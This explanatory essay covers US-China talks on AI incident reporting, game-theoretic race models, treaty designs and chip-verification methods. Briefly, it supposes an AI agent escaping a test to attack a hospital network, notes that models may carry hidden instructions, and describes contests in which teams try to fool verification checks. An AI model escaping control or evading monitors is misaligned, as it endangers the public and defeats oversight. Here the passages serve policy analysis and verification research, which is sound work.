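On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. They discussed AI for the first time in the two countries' trade talks, the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

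A warning channel between the two governments could keep an accident from being mistaken for a deliberate attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and attacks a Chinese hospital network. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers, and a call from American officials within the hour might stop them from retaliating. But they would have to believe the caller, and they might not, because a government could also blame a deliberate attack on a runaway agent.

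The governments left most details open. Public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, also lists a reporting deadline and consequences for failing to report among the issues to settle.

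Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) point out that companies have no role in the proposed system, although they would usually be the first to know about an incident. California gives developers up to 15 days to report many serious incidents, so the US government might have nothing to pass on when China needed to know. Lim and Kok also note that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after US planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

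It isn't clear whether the November talks took place. Bessent had said Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session of the dialogue as due that month, and neither government seems to have announced one by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

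### What each side holds against the other

The US government accuses Chinese developers of stealing from American ones. On 8 September three agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six named Chinese firms of running "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about them. China called the charge groundless. Bessent has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump opposes strict regulation partly because he thinks it would let China overtake the United States.

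China's main complaint is that the United States wants to hold it back. It accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). American proposals for cooperation reinforce this suspicion. In September Dario Amodei wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's help, but in the same essay he called for keeping restrictions on chip sales to China. The state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook".

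Each complaint has some basis. Distillation lets a developer catch up cheaply, and American chip controls aim to keep China behind. These disputes make an early agreement on chips or distillation unlikely, but the two countries could still agree on a limit that both would want even as rivals.

### The choice to race

Suppose each country values a future in which both have safe AI at 100, one in which it alone leads at 140, one in which its rival leads at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both countries limit development, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. If both race, either is equally likely to win, so the race is worth 80 on average to each as long as it doesn't end in catastrophe. Each cell in the table gives the American payoff and then the Chinese one:

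| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States limits | 95, 95 | 16, 112 |
| United States races | 112, 16 | 48, 48 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 48, about half of what they could have had. Jones describes the same prisoner's dilemma among companies.

Now suppose both governments come to believe that racing is more dangerous, with a 40% chance of catastrophe if one country races and 60% if both do:

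| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States limits | 95, 95 | 12, 84 |
| United States races | 84, 12 | 32, 32 |

A country now does best by limiting development if its rival does too, as with the ozone treaty once enough countries had joined. It should limit development if it is at least 65% sure that its rival will. Evidence of danger can therefore partly replace a penalty, if both governments believe it. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi didn't need a formal agreement and could start by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

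### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. A team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and its speed is its skill minus s, so taking fewer precautions makes it faster. The fastest team builds the AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

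If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (n × e)

up to a maximum of 1. Extra precautions help a team only if it wins, which happens one time in n. They also lower its chance of winning, and this costs more when enmity is high. With μ = 2 and full enmity, five teams choose s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity cuts it to 20%.

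When the teams know each other's skill, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake only by making its own AI less safe than the leader's by at least Δ. The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which overtaking isn't worth that sacrifice, which is s = Δ/e. The equations give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and enmity is full:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
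|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning and any lead is likely to be smaller. Knowing how capable the teams are generally adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same. So if the United States and China counted each other's chips without agreeing on a limit, they might race harder.

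The model also helps explain the dispute over chip controls. IFP says the United States has about ten times China's computing power and an eight-month lead in model capabilities, and wants tighter controls to extend that lead. In the model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, but controls that increase enmity can undo the benefit. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the AI is safe with probability 0.8. If controls extend the lead to 0.6 but raise enmity to 1, that probability falls to 0.6.

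The real race is less stark, since companies release a series of models and nobody knows whether one winner will take everything. A government can also restrain its own companies, even if it is losing the race. The numbers show the direction of each effect and are not forecasts.

### Safety research in a race

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and co-authors found that better safety methods can lead racers to take more risk, just as drivers may go faster in a car with better brakes. Suppose that, in the race model, public research gives all five teams a free method that adds 0.2 to the probability that their AI is safe. Each team then cuts its own precautions from 0.4 to 0.2 to gain speed, and the chance of disaster stays at 60%. That chance can rise if the published research also helps weaker teams catch up. It reaches 70% when the range of skill narrows from 2 to 1.5.

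Subsidised research still helps in three situations:

- The method makes precautions cost less speed. If each precaution slows a team half as much as before, the five teams choose s = 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%.
- The method is so effective that teams can't trade all of it away. A free method that makes AI safe 70% of the time leaves a 30% chance of disaster even if the teams take no other precautions.
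- An agreement limits speed, so a team can't convert extra safety into faster development.

A government that funds safety research while the race continues should therefore favour tools that are cheap and quick to use. For example, competing developers are more likely to keep using a monitor that adds 1% to the cost of running a model than one that doubles it. Research and limits on development also work better together than either does alone.

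### What a treaty could limit

The main designs for a treaty differ in what they restrict and how they deal with a country that cheats:

| Design | What it limits | Who checks | What happens to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Large training runs that don't meet safety standards | An international agency | The agency reports it, and other countries decide what to do |
| Chip non-proliferation agreement | Exports of the best AI chips | The same agency, with a register of chips | It can't import new chips until it complies |
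| Ban on the largest training runs | Training above a fixed amount of compute, and some research | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, and as a last resort the destruction of its hardware |
| Limit on automated AI research | How much AI may do to build its own successor | Inspectors, with devices that check how chips are used | Its rival resumes development |

Belfield describes four institutions, which are an inspection agency, a chip agreement, a set of laws and a joint project. The inspection agency would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes nuclear safeguards, checks that countries follow them and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The new agency would begin by comparing what AI companies publish with what they promised, then add remote checks and, after that, visits to data centres.

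Belfield argues that the process of making AI is very visible, in reply to critics who object that AI is software, which inspectors can't see. By 2030 the largest training run might need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. A more serious weakness is that Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, because of general hostility between the two countries, Chinese anger over chip controls and American fear of spies. Such an agency could harmonise rules among the allies but couldn't restrain China.

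The chip agreement would add an incentive to comply by letting only countries that pass the AI agency's checks buy the best chips. It copies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards face restrictions on importing nuclear material. Belfield argues that the agreement would at least give China a way to earn access. According to AsiaOne, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy today is the second-tier H200, so China would have something to gain. But it has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chips, which suggests that access to American chips may become a weaker incentive for restraint every year.

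A full draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, goes much further. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and put those above 10²² under supervision. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use.

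A limit on compute weakens as training becomes more efficient. If developers halved the compute they needed every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban would be much harder to enforce than the limit on chips, because researchers can exchange ideas on a whiteboard. The draft also includes a threat of force against countries that refuse the treaty, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is either not credible or extremely dangerous.

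A limit on automated AI research would interfere less with ordinary uses of AI. Both countries could, for example, apply the compute quotas described earlier to their own developers. IFP suggests a smaller first step: the two governments would use their dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of very rapid progress and prepare ways to check compliance. This is the most realistic of the designs for the next year or two because it requires neither country to slow down yet. It is also the hardest to verify, since a chip designing a better AI looks much like one writing ordinary software.

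### What inspectors would need to check

A treaty limiting AI development would first require a count of advanced chips. Belfield thinks Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could supply most of the data for a register. Each chip would have its own identity number, and its last holder would be responsible if it went missing.

Inspectors can detect large-scale smuggling by checking a random sample of chips. If 2,000 of 100,000 registered chips were missing, inspectors who looked for 200 at random would have a 98% chance of finding that at least one was gone. They could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the sender.

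The register wouldn't cover chips made in Chinese factories. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, so this omission is fairly small today, but it will grow if Chinese production does. Inspectors would eventually have to count chips as they left factories in both countries.

Verifying an agreement would also require finding any undeclared data centres. Satellites and infrared sensors can spot large buildings that give off heat, and intelligence agencies can track purchases of chips and equipment. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union's refusal to allow on-site inspections blocked several agreements, and early arms control treaties relied instead on satellites and other national intelligence. Limits on AI would be harder to verify this way, because a satellite can't show what a known data centre is computing.

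IFP describes four ways to check how chips are used without revealing company secrets:

- Meters record a data centre's power use and other signals, from which inspectors infer whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.
- Secure parts inside a chip confirm facts about its work.
- Inspectors repeat a small random sample of computations to see whether they match what the operator declared.
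- A trusted AI system examines everything, reports only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then erases its memory.

All four methods are immature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people work on such methods. The AI inspector is the most useful in theory, but both governments would have to trust the same model, and nobody can yet prove that a model contains no hidden instructions.

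### Why pay for verification now

IFP wants the American government, AI companies and donors to form a consortium to develop these tools. The consortium would arrange testbeds, which are small clusters that researchers can modify, attack and break. One advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster might cost tens of millions, so few universities can do this work alone.

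The consortium would also run prize competitions, with small prizes for solving well-defined problems such as identifying a chip's task from its power use. In a larger contest, companies or national institutes would each receive a cluster and sign mock treaties with each other. A team could win money by cheating without being caught or by proving that another team had cheated. This contest is a good design because a meter that works in a laboratory where nobody cheats may fail against engineers who are paid to fool it.

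The best tools would then go into a fully verifiable data centre, where intelligence agencies would try to evade the checks. IFP also wants two American agencies to fund the research directly. DARPA, the military research agency, would build working prototypes, as its predecessor did in Project Vela to detect secret nuclear tests, and the National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying science.

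People who expect no treaty still have reasons to support spending on verification tools. Location checks would help the United States catch chip smugglers and allow it to sell more chips to friendly countries. Companies could use verification tools to show each other that they hadn't trained a model on dangerous virus research. These tools also take years to develop, while a disaster could make governments want an agreement within weeks. If the tools weren't ready, governments might have only crude options, such as shutting down data centres. People who fear a heavy-handed pause should therefore support developing tools that would make a narrower one possible.

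The programme would need to reduce risk only slightly to justify its cost. Suppose the whole programme costs $200 million, which is a guess, and there is only a 5% chance that governments ever use its tools in a treaty. Under the valuation Shulman and Thornley use, it would pay for itself if the tools then lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 160,000, even without counting the value of catching smugglers.

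### The case against limits

A country that keeps its promise while its rival cheats could end up far behind. This is the best argument against signing a treaty that nobody can check. But checks don't have to be perfect. In the first payoff table, a country that cheats successfully gets 112, compared with 95 for keeping the agreement. If the other country catches the cheating early and resumes its own development, both get 48. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than compliance once the chance of early detection exceeds about 27%. This threshold would be higher if a short head start could give the cheating country a decisive lead, which is plausible once AI does most AI research.

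Limits would also delay benefits such as new medicines. If better AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay would lead to a million more deaths. The delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction by about 0.012 percentage points. That is plausible if companies used the delay for safety research, but not if it merely postponed the same race. A limit on new frontier models would still let people use existing ones, which hospitals and businesses have hardly begun to exploit.

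The argument about power is harder to answer. A treaty that allowed only a few approved projects would favour the countries and companies that already lead, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favours the states that already had bombs. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Pakistan told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". At the same meeting, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that his staff had tried to use closed American models to defend against the summer's attack, but the models' safeguards had blocked them. They used an open Chinese model instead.

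Supporters of limits can reply that an unrestricted race also concentrates power. IFP warns that a company whose AI improves itself could keep its best models private and gain a huge advantage. A treaty could reduce the unfairness by exempting smaller models and guaranteeing poorer countries access to approved models, which is why Belfield's agency would share benefits as well as inspect. A few governments would still control the most powerful systems, which is a reason to make limits temporary and narrow, and to give other countries votes in the agency that enforces them.

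### What a middle power can do

Countries without leading developers can make an agreement between the United States and China easier to reach, though they can't negotiate the two countries' limits themselves. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, looks at how Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, could do this through the group. The G20 is small enough for real negotiation and contains most of the countries that matter, including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and India, as well as the EU.

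The G20 decides by consensus, and its chair can set the agenda but can't compel anyone. Britain would do better to ask for something modest, such as a common definition of a serious AI incident and a deadline for reporting one. That would fill two of the gaps in the US-China channel and let other countries use the same rules. Amodei similarly proposed to the Security Council that countries start with agreements they can all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify them.

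Middle powers can also pay for verification, where success depends mostly on the best single effort because one working device could serve every treaty. If Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea each contributed $10 million, they could build a testbed without waiting for the United States. Their institutes could enter IFP's mock-treaty contest and invite Chinese engineers to try to break what they build.

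China would have some reason to trust a device from a third country more than an American one, though perhaps not much more if that country were Britain, which shares intelligence with the United States. Singapore, which has brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on safety priorities, might be a better place to build and test the device.
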